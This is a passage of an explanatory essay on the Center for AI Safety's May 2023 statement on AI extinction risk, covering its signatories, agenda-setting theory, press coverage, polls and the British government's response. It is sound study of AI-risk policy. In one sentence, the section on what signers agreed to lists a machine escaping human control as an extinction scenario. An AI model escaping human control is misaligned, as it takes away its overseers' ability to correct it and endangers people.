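# The May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk and its influence on government policy

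## What the statement said and how its influence can be judged

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The full text is: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Extinction risk here means the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Officials also use the wider term "existential risk", which includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control.

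Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed the statement, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter sent a week later. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the technique behind current AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The Center, which organised the statement, noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leader of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed.

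The sentence contains no proposal. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that it did not say what the risks were, how severe they were, how they might be reduced or who should reduce them. The statement was so short that Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, had to assure Fortune readers that he was quoting all of it. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called for guardrails and new institutions but did not specify any.

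This was by design. In a short preamble, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. They also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously, so that each expert would know this and know that the others knew it too. In their announcement on the web forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can express in public without seeming extreme. Their stated aim was therefore to change what people would discuss. Whether the statement also changed what governments did is harder to judge, because governments had already begun to act.

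### The six months before

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text in reply to users' requests, for free in late November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, according to *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company claimed top-level scores on several standardised tests, including the bar exam, though the model kept some of the main weaknesses of earlier versions.

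Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the halt never happened. The British government took a relaxed approach in a white paper on AI regulation published the same month. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that ministers wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, though they allowed that developments such as ChatGPT might change that.

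On 1 May Hinton announced that he had left Google. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or further, but no longer did.

Three days later, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden dropped in. The White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but not extinction. It also described the meeting as part of a "broader, ongoing effort" that included earlier documents such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. By contrast, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats"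 among the topics discussed when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before all three appeared as signatories.

Governments were already considering AI regulation when the statement was published. DW reported that the organisers had timed its release to coincide with a meeting in Sweden, where American and European officials expected to discuss regulating AI. The European Union already had a draft AI law.

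### Agenda-setting and adoption

A campaign can succeed in two ways. It can get officials to give a problem serious attention, which political scientists call agenda-setting. It can also lead to adoption, meaning that officials approve a particular law, institution, budget or commitment. Many problems get serious attention but never lead to adoption.

The standard account of how the two connect comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984 after studying the federal government. He defined an agenda as the list of subjects to which officials, and people outside government who work closely with them, are "paying some serious attention at any given time". *What Enables and Constrains the Inclusion of the Social Determinants of Health*, a review of research on health policy, quotes this definition in full. An agenda is always short because officials face far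 more problems than they have time to attend to.

Kingdon pictured policymaking as three streams that flow side by side, mostly independently of each other:

- The problem stream holds the conditions that people have come to regard as something government ought to fix. A disaster, a new statistic or a persuasive story can put a condition there.
- The policy stream holds proposals. Researchers, civil servants and interest groups circulate them and revise them, often for years, until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to approve them.
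- The politics stream holds elections, party majorities, pressure from organised interests and what politicians take to be the national mood.

Major change becomes possible when the three meet, during what Kingdon called a window of opportunity. At that point, officials are paying attention to the problem, a workable proposal exists, and someone in power has a motive to choose it. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), a review of the theory, stresses that most windows close before anyone uses them.

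In this model, people who want a particular measure prepare it in advance, rather than waiting for officials to spot a problem, commission some options and pick the best, as in civics textbooks. They do this because attention shifts quickly and good proposals take a long time to prepare, so by the time a problem becomes prominent it is usually too late to start designing an answer. In Kingdon's phrase, they "lie in wait in and around government" until a problem comes along to which they can attach their measure.

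The statement belongs to the problem stream, and one thing it did there was compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Officials can understand any problem in several ways, and the way they understand it affects which remedies look sensible. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which governments have treated at various times as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a harmful product that adults are free to buy, and part of an epidemic. In early 2023 officials could likewise see AI as an industry to encourage, a source of discrimination and fraud, or a matter of national security. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war favours remedies that governments already use for those dangers, such as international agreements and specialised public bodies.

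Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, uses the political scientist Åsa Knaggård's term "problem broker" for someone who gets a matter recognised as a public problem without proposing what to do about it. The Center for AI Safety fits this description well, at least when it published the statement on 30 May 2023. Problem brokers depend on other people to supply the measures, and those people may have had their own plans for some time.

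Scholars of the model differ somewhat on how far a problem broker can get alone. *Travelling Far and Wide*, an article that applies the model to autocracies, gives a strict reading in which even a change in the agenda requires a viable proposal and at least one elected leader, such as the relevant minister, who will work for it. Cairney and Zahariadis are slightly less strict. They argue that officials may not keep paying attention to a problem unless they know that a solution exists. If that is right, a warning without a remedy could have a lasting effect only where somebody else had a remedy ready, so its effect would vary greatly from one government to the next.

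Later work divides Kingdon's window in two. Signé describes an agenda window followed by a decision window, with different people in charge of each. Camilla Bakken Øvald, one of the scholars he reviews, argues that the agenda window typically produces a commitment, which may be quite vague, rather than a finished proposal. Politicians then bargain over what the commitment will mean, and vetoes, party majorities and new participants can all change or defeat it. A summit promise and a binding law are both government responses to a warning, but only the law has passed through the decision window.

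### Four tests of influence

Crediting the statement with a government act requires a claim about what officials would probably have done without it. That cannot be observed, but four kinds of evidence bear on it: timing, citation by officials, the testimony of insiders, and comparison with similar appeals.

Timing is the easiest to check. If officials had settled on a measure before 30 May 2023, the statement's publication cannot have caused it. For instance, the UK Government's record of 24 May already mentions Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce and its £100 million in funding, so the statement did not create it. But timing alone cannot show that the statement influenced a later measure, and in this case there are two strong reasons for doubt. First, ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed scientists and ministers in the same months, so a professor who signed the statement in May and a minister who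 funded a laboratory in July may both have been reacting to those products. Second, as Kingdon points out, some measures are drafted in advance by people who then wait for an occasion to propose them. Without the statement, they might well have found another occasion in June.

Citation is somewhat better evidence. An official who refers to the statement in a speech or policy document must have known about it and thought it would help persuade an audience, which is a fair sign that the problem had reached the agenda. Citation is much weaker evidence about adoption, since politicians readily quote whatever supports a decision they have already made. A study by Daniel Schiff, reported by Signé, gives some support to this concern. It found that public attention to AI on social media led the attention of the US Congress when the discussion concerned economics, but not when it concerned ethics.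 Signé suggests that policymakers may pick out the signals that match their existing priorities. The absence of a citation also proves little, because a minister can be shaken by a warning and never mention it in public.

A government measure can follow the statement and cite it without being a result of it. Suppose a ministry decides in February 2023 to open a laboratory for testing AI models. The treasury approves the money in April, and the ministry sets the opening for July. The statement appears on 30 May, and the minister quotes it in her speech at the opening. The laboratory would have opened on the same day without the statement.

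The statement might still have mattered to such a ministry in smaller ways. Perhaps the treasury doubled the budget in June, or the minister added loss of control over AI to the dangers that the laboratory would study. Asking only whether the laboratory exists because of the statement would leave out this kind of influence. It makes sense to ask separately whether the statement affected a measure's existence, date, size and stated purpose.

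Testimony can settle some of this. A civil servant who sat in the April budget meeting knows that the decision came before the statement, and one who watched a minister change course in June may know why. No other evidence comes as close to officials' reasoning. But witnesses have interests. Campaigners and funders like to believe that their work succeeded, advisers may exaggerate their own part, and ministers prefer to look as though they acted on their own judgement. People also tend to remember a confused few months as a story with a turning point. An insider's account deserves more weight when it runs against the speaker's interest or when a document from the time supports it, and less when the speaker helped to organise the statement.

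Comparison comes closest to showing what governments would have done without the statement. If other appeals by prominent scientists drew much the same response, then the general alarm of 2023 probably explains most of that response and the statement little of it. If other appeals drew no response, then something about the statement, its signatories or its timing made the difference. Responses can also be compared between capitals. The same words reached London, Washington and Brussels on the same day, so any difference in what followed must come from local conditions. Kingdon's successors would expect such differences. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, whose work Signé summarises, found that even disasters do not open a policy window automatically, and that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use them.

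Comparison is limited because there are few cases, and they differ in several ways at once. The closest match is the pause letter, which came out ten weeks earlier and shared some signatories, including Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. But its signatories asked for something specific, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the later statement. By the end of May, officials had also had ten more weeks to get used to the idea, partly because of the letter.

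## How one sentence gathered so many signatories

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of asking scientists to sign one sentence instead of a letter. He hoped a shorter text would draw wider agreement. By then he had been arguing with colleagues about extinction risk for a decade. In his memoir *Diary of a doomer*, he recalls arriving at the University of Montreal in 2013 and finding that most AI researchers had hardly thought about the danger. Almost everyone he raised it with mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the subject had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared talking about it would harm their careers.

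*Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), a comment piece in New Scientist, described the White House press secretary laughing at a question about whether AI might kill everyone on Earth, and asked why more experts were not speaking up. The statement appeared about six weeks later.

The Center for AI Safety wrote the sentence and collected the signatures. It was a small organisation, with a staff of "more than a dozen" according to *Dan Hendrycks*, TIME's profile of its director. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the organisers first shared the text with a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed.

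Other people could apply through the website by giving their name, job title, employer and work email address. The Center for AI Safety checked each signatory by email or through personal contact, and published only the names it considered notable enough, because it thought a selective list would carry more authority. The checking took time, and in the first days one supporter complained that well-known people had signed but were not listed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, noted in *AI 14 a very good sentence* (2023) that he had signed and was missing too. The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of how many people were willing to sign.

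Hendrycks gave Roose two reasons for leaving out proposals. A short text could bring together experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about the nature of the risks or the right response. He also thought that pushing "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message.

He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. Even within AI, he said, people wrongly believed that there were only "a handful of doomers". Krueger's account of the taboo supports him, but the description does not fit everyone at the top of the list. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had publicly told a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier that the technology could "go quite wrong". Yoshua Bengio does not seem to have been hiding a worry either. Krueger recalls Bengio, one of his supervisors in Montreal, putting such concerns down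 to people reading too much science fiction. They argued about it on their research group's mailing list in a thread of 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Bengio later changed his mind. The list mixes people who had kept quiet with people who had recently become worried, and it does not show how many there were of each.

### What a signer agreed to

Most phrases in the sentence commit a signer to less than a quick reading suggests.

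Anyone who accepts the word "mitigating" accepts that people can lower the risk and ought to try. The word doesn't specify a target or method, so slowing AI development, testing models before release and funding more safety research would all qualify. People who think the danger is slight can accept it too. The economist Garett Jones, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it a very careful word, since cutting a small risk in half still counts as mitigating it. Mowshowitz saw no problem with this, because the risk need not be high for the effort to be worthwhile.

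A signer might put the chance of extinction from AI at only one in a thousand. With eight billion people alive, that still amounts to eight million expected deaths, and halving the risk would prevent four million of them on average. So this signer can endorse the same sentence as someone who puts the chance at one in two.

The word "extinction" is hard to soften. A signer accepts that AI could kill every human being, and that the chance is real enough to deserve attention. But the statement gives no probability or date. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, three academic and industry critics of the statement, guessed that most signers thought runaway AI was still a long way off and would need a major scientific advance. Signers who believed this could still sign honestly. The words "from AI" also leave the cause open, so a scientist who finds one scenario absurd may sign because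 of another. The possible scenarios include a machine that escapes human control, a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus, and a nuclear war that starts with a false alarm from an automated system.

At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He said so two days after the statement's release, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI was about as serious as pandemics and nuclear war, which deserve effort but not panic. The headlines surprised him. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" rather than the comparison, and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

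By endorsing "a global priority", signers accepted that the problem deserves effort from more than one country. They did not have to agree on whether it was the top priority, which other priorities should give way, or whose priority it should be. Governments and companies could each read the sentence as a message to the other. The signers had endorsed only the sentence, but in the press release Hendrycks was more definite. He addressed both governments and companies, and asked for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

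The last phrase, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", groups AI with problems that governments already recognise. It leaves open whether an AI catastrophe is as likely or as deadly as the other two. Jones thought the comparison allowed for a wide range of outcomes, but Mowshowitz replied that "extinction" was not at all ambiguous about the outcome. Schneier took the comparison to be the statement's main point. He thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, and called this "a really low bar". Mowshowitz also thought the world was doing too little about pandemics and nuclear war. If so, a government could meet the literal standard by giving AI the same inadequate attention.

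The phrase probably helped recruit people from other fields because it ranks AI alongside their own concerns, not above them. The sentence does not mention climate change, but "such as" allows for risks beyond those it lists, and the climate scientist Alan Robock and the climate writer Bill McKibben both signed.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this kind of bargain in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. He observed that people often agree on a conclusion without agreeing on why it is right. For example, some want to protect an endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, while others care about the stability of the ecosystem or hope the species will yield a medicine. They can all support protecting it without settling which reason is best, and a society that had to settle such questions first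 would get very little done.

Sunstein also described the opposite kind of incomplete agreement, in which people share a general principle but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. For example, people may all favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action.

The statement is incomplete in both ways. Its signers had different reasons for signing. Scott Niekum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) that his worries ranged from near-term effects on minority populations to longer-term catastrophe. Signers also drew very different practical conclusions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote when he signed that companies should build and deploy AI "with exceptional care". Krueger now wants governments to stop the race to superintelligent AI, and has suggested that they could do so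 by getting rid of the most advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Both positions are compatible with the statement, even though Krueger's would end Google DeepMind's main business.

This makes the statement a weaker agreement than the one about the endangered species. The people in Sunstein's example disagree about reasons but agree on what to do, whereas the signers had not agreed on anything that a minister could carry out.

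The organisers got a much longer list of signatories by leaving out proposals, since each one would have put off some supporters. If 350 people would sign a bare warning, and each added proposal put off a tenth of those who remained, five proposals would leave about 207 signatures. Hendrycks's list of 30 would leave about 15. Real losses would be less regular, because people who dislike one proposal tend to dislike similar ones, but the example shows why a text that asks for nothing can attract people who would not all support any one programme.

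Few people at the leading AI companies signed the pause letter, which is unsurprising since it asked them to stop work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. Both he and the heads of three companies whose work he wants to stop later signed the Center for AI Safety statement.

George McGowan, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, suggested that the sentence was the strongest description of the risk that all the important signatories would accept. If so, its wording reflects the opinion of whichever of them was least worried, and many signatories held stronger views than the one they signed. This explanation seems broadly right, but it assumes that everyone read the sentence the same way, and Schneier read it differently.

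### Who signed and who did not

Roose counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories when the statement was released. The list later grew, and *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), a post on a personal blog, puts the eventual total at more than 500, a figure best treated as approximate.

Academics formed the largest group. Haydn Belfield, a researcher whose count Mowshowitz quotes, found more than 250 university professors in the first week. Some had co-written standard textbooks: Stuart Russell on AI, Bengio on deep learning, and Andrew Barto on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. But many of the professors did not study AI. The Center for AI Safety list of 31 May 2023 contains a long run of physicists and astronomers, then one of philosophers and a shorter one of psychologists. This order suggests that the organisers recruited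 people, or at least added their names, one discipline at a time.

Many employees of the AI companies signed, as well as their chief executives. At least 30 signatories gave Google DeepMind as their employer, and at least 15 gave OpenAI. They ranged from founders to engineers and included the leaders of teams working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. At Anthropic, a smaller company, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, along with the president and several co-founders. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer also signed.

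The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, sent the following week, reported signatories from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Brazil. The Chinese signatories matter because the statement is about a global priority. Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appeared near the top of the list. They signed as individual scientists, so their signatures do not indicate the Chinese government's policy.

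A few signatories held public office. Ted Lieu was a California Democrat in the US House of Representatives, and his name appeared within days of the release. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, and Lord Browne of Ladyton sat in Britain's House of Lords. Lieu's signature meant that at least one member of Congress publicly called extinction risk a priority, but it did not commit him to any bill. More of the signatories were former officials. By 2024 the Center for AI Safety list included a former prime minister of Nepal, a former president of Estonia, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence. Several had spent years working on the dangers that the sentence compares to AI.

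Meta's leaders were the most conspicuous absence among the large AI developers. Yann LeCun, who led the company's AI research, had openly dismissed fears of extinction for some time. He had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so his refusal to sign split the three scientists most closely associated with deep learning. One Meta AI research scientist, Felix Juefei Xu, does appear on the 2024 list.

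Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, also did not sign. He titled his reply *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), although he wrote that he really respected some of the scientists who had signed. Elsewhere he said he worried about pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and argued for faster AI development to help deal with them. Ng and LeCun had looked at much the same technology as Hinton and reached the opposite conclusion.

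### What the signatures are evidence of

The list is good evidence that worry about extinction had spread well beyond a fringe. The signatories included two of the three deep-learning laureates and hundreds of others, more than a "handful of doomers," in Hendrycks's phrase. The list also suggests that speaking up had become safer. Krueger's colleagues had once feared for their careers, but by June 2023 a young researcher could point out that people who wrote her textbooks had signed. Belfield argued that the many professors on the list had no business model to protect or product to promote, so the companies' interests could not account for most of the names.

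The list of signatories is poor evidence about how likely extinction is. A signature shows that someone thinks the risk deserves attention, but not whether they put it at one in a thousand or one in two, and more names would not change this. Many signatories also had no special knowledge of AI. A professor of astronomy can judge whether an argument is coherent but is not well placed to predict how a future model will behave.

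The list also does not measure opinion among AI researchers. The organisers chose whom to approach first and whose names to publish, and they did not publish how many people declined. A survey of a random sample would also record the views of researchers who were not worried. The signatures were probably not independent either. Hinton's support came early, and some later signers may have relied partly on his judgement. If so, 350 names represent fewer than 350 separate assessments of the risk. This is a drawback of the "common knowledge" that the organisers wanted to create, because people who can see what respected colleagues think are more likely to follow them.

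Schneier's case adds some doubt about whether even a verified signature shows full agreement. The Center could confirm that he had signed, but not that he believed every word, and his name was still on the list in 2024. He explained his reservations publicly, but other signers may have kept similar ones private. Still, the statement was only 22 words long, so most signers presumably knew that it mentioned extinction.

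Finally, signing the statement did not imply support for any particular policy. In the week after the release, the Center for AI Safety announced its support for several proposals from AI ethics researchers, including legal liability for developers whose systems cause harm and a right for people to override automated decisions. It did so in its own name, and the professors, executives and congressman had not agreed to these proposals when they signed.

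## What the statement did to press coverage and public opinion

A public warning can reach politicians through their voters. The press reports it, readers come to see the danger as real, and enough of them care about it at election time for politicians to take notice. If any of these steps fails, the warning has to reach politicians some other way.

There is decent evidence that press coverage affects which issues the public considers important. In 1972 the media scholars McCombs and Shaw found that news coverage has more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they conclude. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites later Swedish research in which the public came to see heavily covered issues as more important. Whether public opinion then influences politicians seems to depend on the country. American state legislators respond strongly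 to it, according to one study the paper cites, but in European party systems voters more often follow politicians. Swedish voters did so on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s. A warning that moved the public should therefore have put more pressure on politicians in Washington than in Stockholm.

### Executives first, scientists second

The Center for AI Safety presented the statement as a warning from scientists. Its press release was headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn" and named Hinton and Bengio before Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Several journalists gave industry more prominence. The New York Times headline credited "industry leaders", DW's credited "top AI executives", and Fortune's named only Altman. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) attributed the statement to "industry professionals" and listed Altman, Hassabis and Hinton, in that order. Four articles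 are too few to represent the coverage, but someone who read only these headlines would not have learned that professors were the largest group of signatories.

This may have mattered because 82% of American voters in a July 2023 poll did not trust the executives to regulate AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. Some readers may have discounted a warning that seemed to come from executives. Others may have found it more alarming because the makers of the technology had signed it. Nobody seems to have tested which reaction was more common.

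Some of the coverage was dramatic. *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critical essay in Freethink, cites a June 2023 TIME cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". A week after the statement, the Columbia Journalism Review published *Q&A* (2023), an interview about how to cover it. Its introduction suggested that journalists might have to get used to covering AI as an existential question, since experts were at least debating the threat.

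It is harder to establish whether coverage of extinction risk grew after 30 May, because no published study seems to have counted articles before and after that date. The largest relevant study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used a language model to classify the harms described in 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles, or about 1,180. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, in 32.9%.

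Allaham and colleagues give one figure for the whole period, so they cannot show whether coverage of extinction jumped in June 2023. They do show that extinction was a minor theme in a period that includes the 17 months after the statement. The percentages are approximate because the model put about 15% of a test sample into a clearly wrong category.

Bruinsma and colleagues read opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers up to 25 October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Thirty-one focused on short-term risks and 11 on long-term or existential ones, while the rest had no central argument about risk. Both kinds of warning became more frequent from January 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but the short-term ones increased faster. One of the long-term pieces, which accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared in February, three months before the statement. Politicians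 wrote 14 of the 74 pieces, none of them about long-term risk.

British newspapers had also covered AI and existential risk before the statement. A search described in a University of Nottingham blog post found about 200 British newspaper articles on the subject, the earliest from 2007.

### Polls on the sentence itself

Pollsters asked Americans about the statement within days. The polling company YouGov included it in *Views on AI* (2023), a survey of its online panel. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered, based on its mix of ages, incomes, party loyalties and other characteristics.

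In July, YouGov asked about the statement again for the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. The online poll of voters had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to the institute's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes*. Public First, a research company, used the same wording in Britain. The *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, used almost the same wording in nine countries.

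The two Harvard surveys came later. The Harvard Undergraduate Association surveyed students in 2024, and in March 2026 a physicist and an AI safety researcher surveyed an audience before and after a public talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports both sets of results.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Agreed with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
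| YouGov | 1–5 June 2023 | 2,000 US adult citizens | 55% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | 59% |
| AI Policy Institute | 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% |
| Public First | 2023 | British public | 48% |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 9–13 October 2023 | About 1,100 adults in each of nine countries | 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea) |
| Harvard Undergraduate Association | 2024 | 273 students | About 40% |
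| Kestin and Soares | 11 March 2026 | 89 people at a talk | 93% before, 96% after |

The polls in the table are not comparable enough to show a trend. Agreement was 15 points higher in YouGov's July poll than in its June poll, but the June poll sampled adult citizens and the July poll sampled voters. The June poll also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 27% chose it. Only 18% disagreed, so about 75% of those who took a side agreed. How undecided people are counted can therefore change the result by more than the gap between the two polls. The same calculation gives about 69% for Rethink Priorities and 80% for Public First, which makes agreement higher among the British public than the American public.

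The Harvard results come from unusual groups. The 2026 audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their high agreement is unsurprising. The students were young, and Rethink Priorities also found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24. But it estimated majority support even in that group, so age does not fully explain the students' 40%.

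People could also agree with the statement without being very worried. In June, Rethink Priorities asked respondents how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but half the population would give 15% or less, and the most common answer was around 1%. People may not hold firm views on this. In April, when Rethink Priorities offered verbal options instead of percentages, an estimated 66% called extinction "not at all likely".

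Rethink Priorities also asked people why they disagreed with the statement. The most common reason was that other problems deserved priority. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, according to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

### Whether opinion moved

The Center's own press release suggests that worry was already widespread. It said the statement "affirms growing public sentiment" and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. This matches the headline of Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), published on 17 May, 13 days before the statement. The article's wording is weaker, since 61% believed that AI *could* threaten civilisation. Another poll from early 2023, in a collection kept by the research project AI Impacts, found 55% worried about AI as an existential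 threat.

Only polls that asked the same question before and after 30 May can show whether the statement increased this worry. Comparable polling on AI over long periods is rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out, but a few series exist.

Rethink Priorities ran the polls closest to the statement's release. On 14 April and again on 2 and 3 June, just after the statement, it asked Americans how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. An estimated 71% worried at most a little in April, and 68% in June. A random person in June would have had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random person in April, where 50% would mean no difference. The change is tiny and may not be real. But the question covered all of AI's negative effects, and a person could come to fear extinction without thinking about it every day.

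On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. On 20 November, YouGov asked 1,989 adults and got 43%. The fall is only slightly larger than the margin of error, so it may not reflect a real change, but there is no sign of a lasting rise. Concern could have risen briefly in June and faded by November.

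MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* shows that the figure then fell to 36% at the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) reported that it was 37% in March 2025 and returned to 43% in June. The drop in concern 18 months after the statement suggests that the warning did not have a lasting effect on public opinion.

In Britain, by contrast, public opinion appears to have shifted. YouGov's British survey (2023) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share who chose robots or AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in June 2023, and no other cause gained support. Over roughly the same period, support for government contingency plans against AI threats rose by 20 points to 64%. But the same period also included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, and the poll cannot separate the statement's effect from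 theirs. Even after the rise, Britons chose nuclear war (55%) and pandemics (29%) far more often than AI, so most had not adopted the statement's comparison of AI with those risks.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment to isolate the effect of the statement's warning, but the Harvard event is a partial substitute. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book under discussion, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 40–60% before the event and 60–80% afterwards. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it.

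People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Agreement with the statement was already too high to rise much, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. Still, the results make it plausible that an hour of argument can persuade newcomers, at least briefly. People who saw a headline about the statement in May 2023 were exposed to far less argument.

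Concern is much higher now. In September 2026, a poll found that 63% of Americans feared that AI could end humanity (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) attributes the poll to Politico. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac connected its poll to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. It asked about a potential threat, which people can accept more easily than the prediction YouGov asked about, so the 73% does not mean that concern has risen by 30 points since 2023.

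According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The statement seems unlikely to explain a gap that opened so much later.

### Concern that rarely decides votes

Few people ranked AI among the issues that mattered most to them. AI Impacts reviewed American polls from 2023 and found that most people agreed with the statement, but fewer than 1% called AI the most important political issue. This was still largely true three years later. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

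In the summer of 2023, a minister or member of Congress who read the polls could reasonably conclude that action on extinction risk would be popular, but that ignoring it would lose them very few votes. Voters may rank issues by what politicians are already arguing about, in which case AI would rise in the ranking if candidates fought over it, but politicians would have to act first.

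## How the warning reached the British government and shaped its summit

Voters put little pressure on British ministers over extinction risk, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded to the statement on the day it came out. Eight days later he announced an international summit on AI safety, and in October he quoted the full statement in a speech. This is strong evidence that the statement had reached him and that he found it useful. It is harder to show that it caused his actions, because he had discussed "existential threats" with three of its signatories on 24 May, six days before publication.

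### Before the statement

The UK government mentioned existential risk in one sentence of its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. It proposed a central team to monitor risks that no single regulator covered, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as AI biosecurity risks and existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks). In the next paragraph, it wrote that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk.

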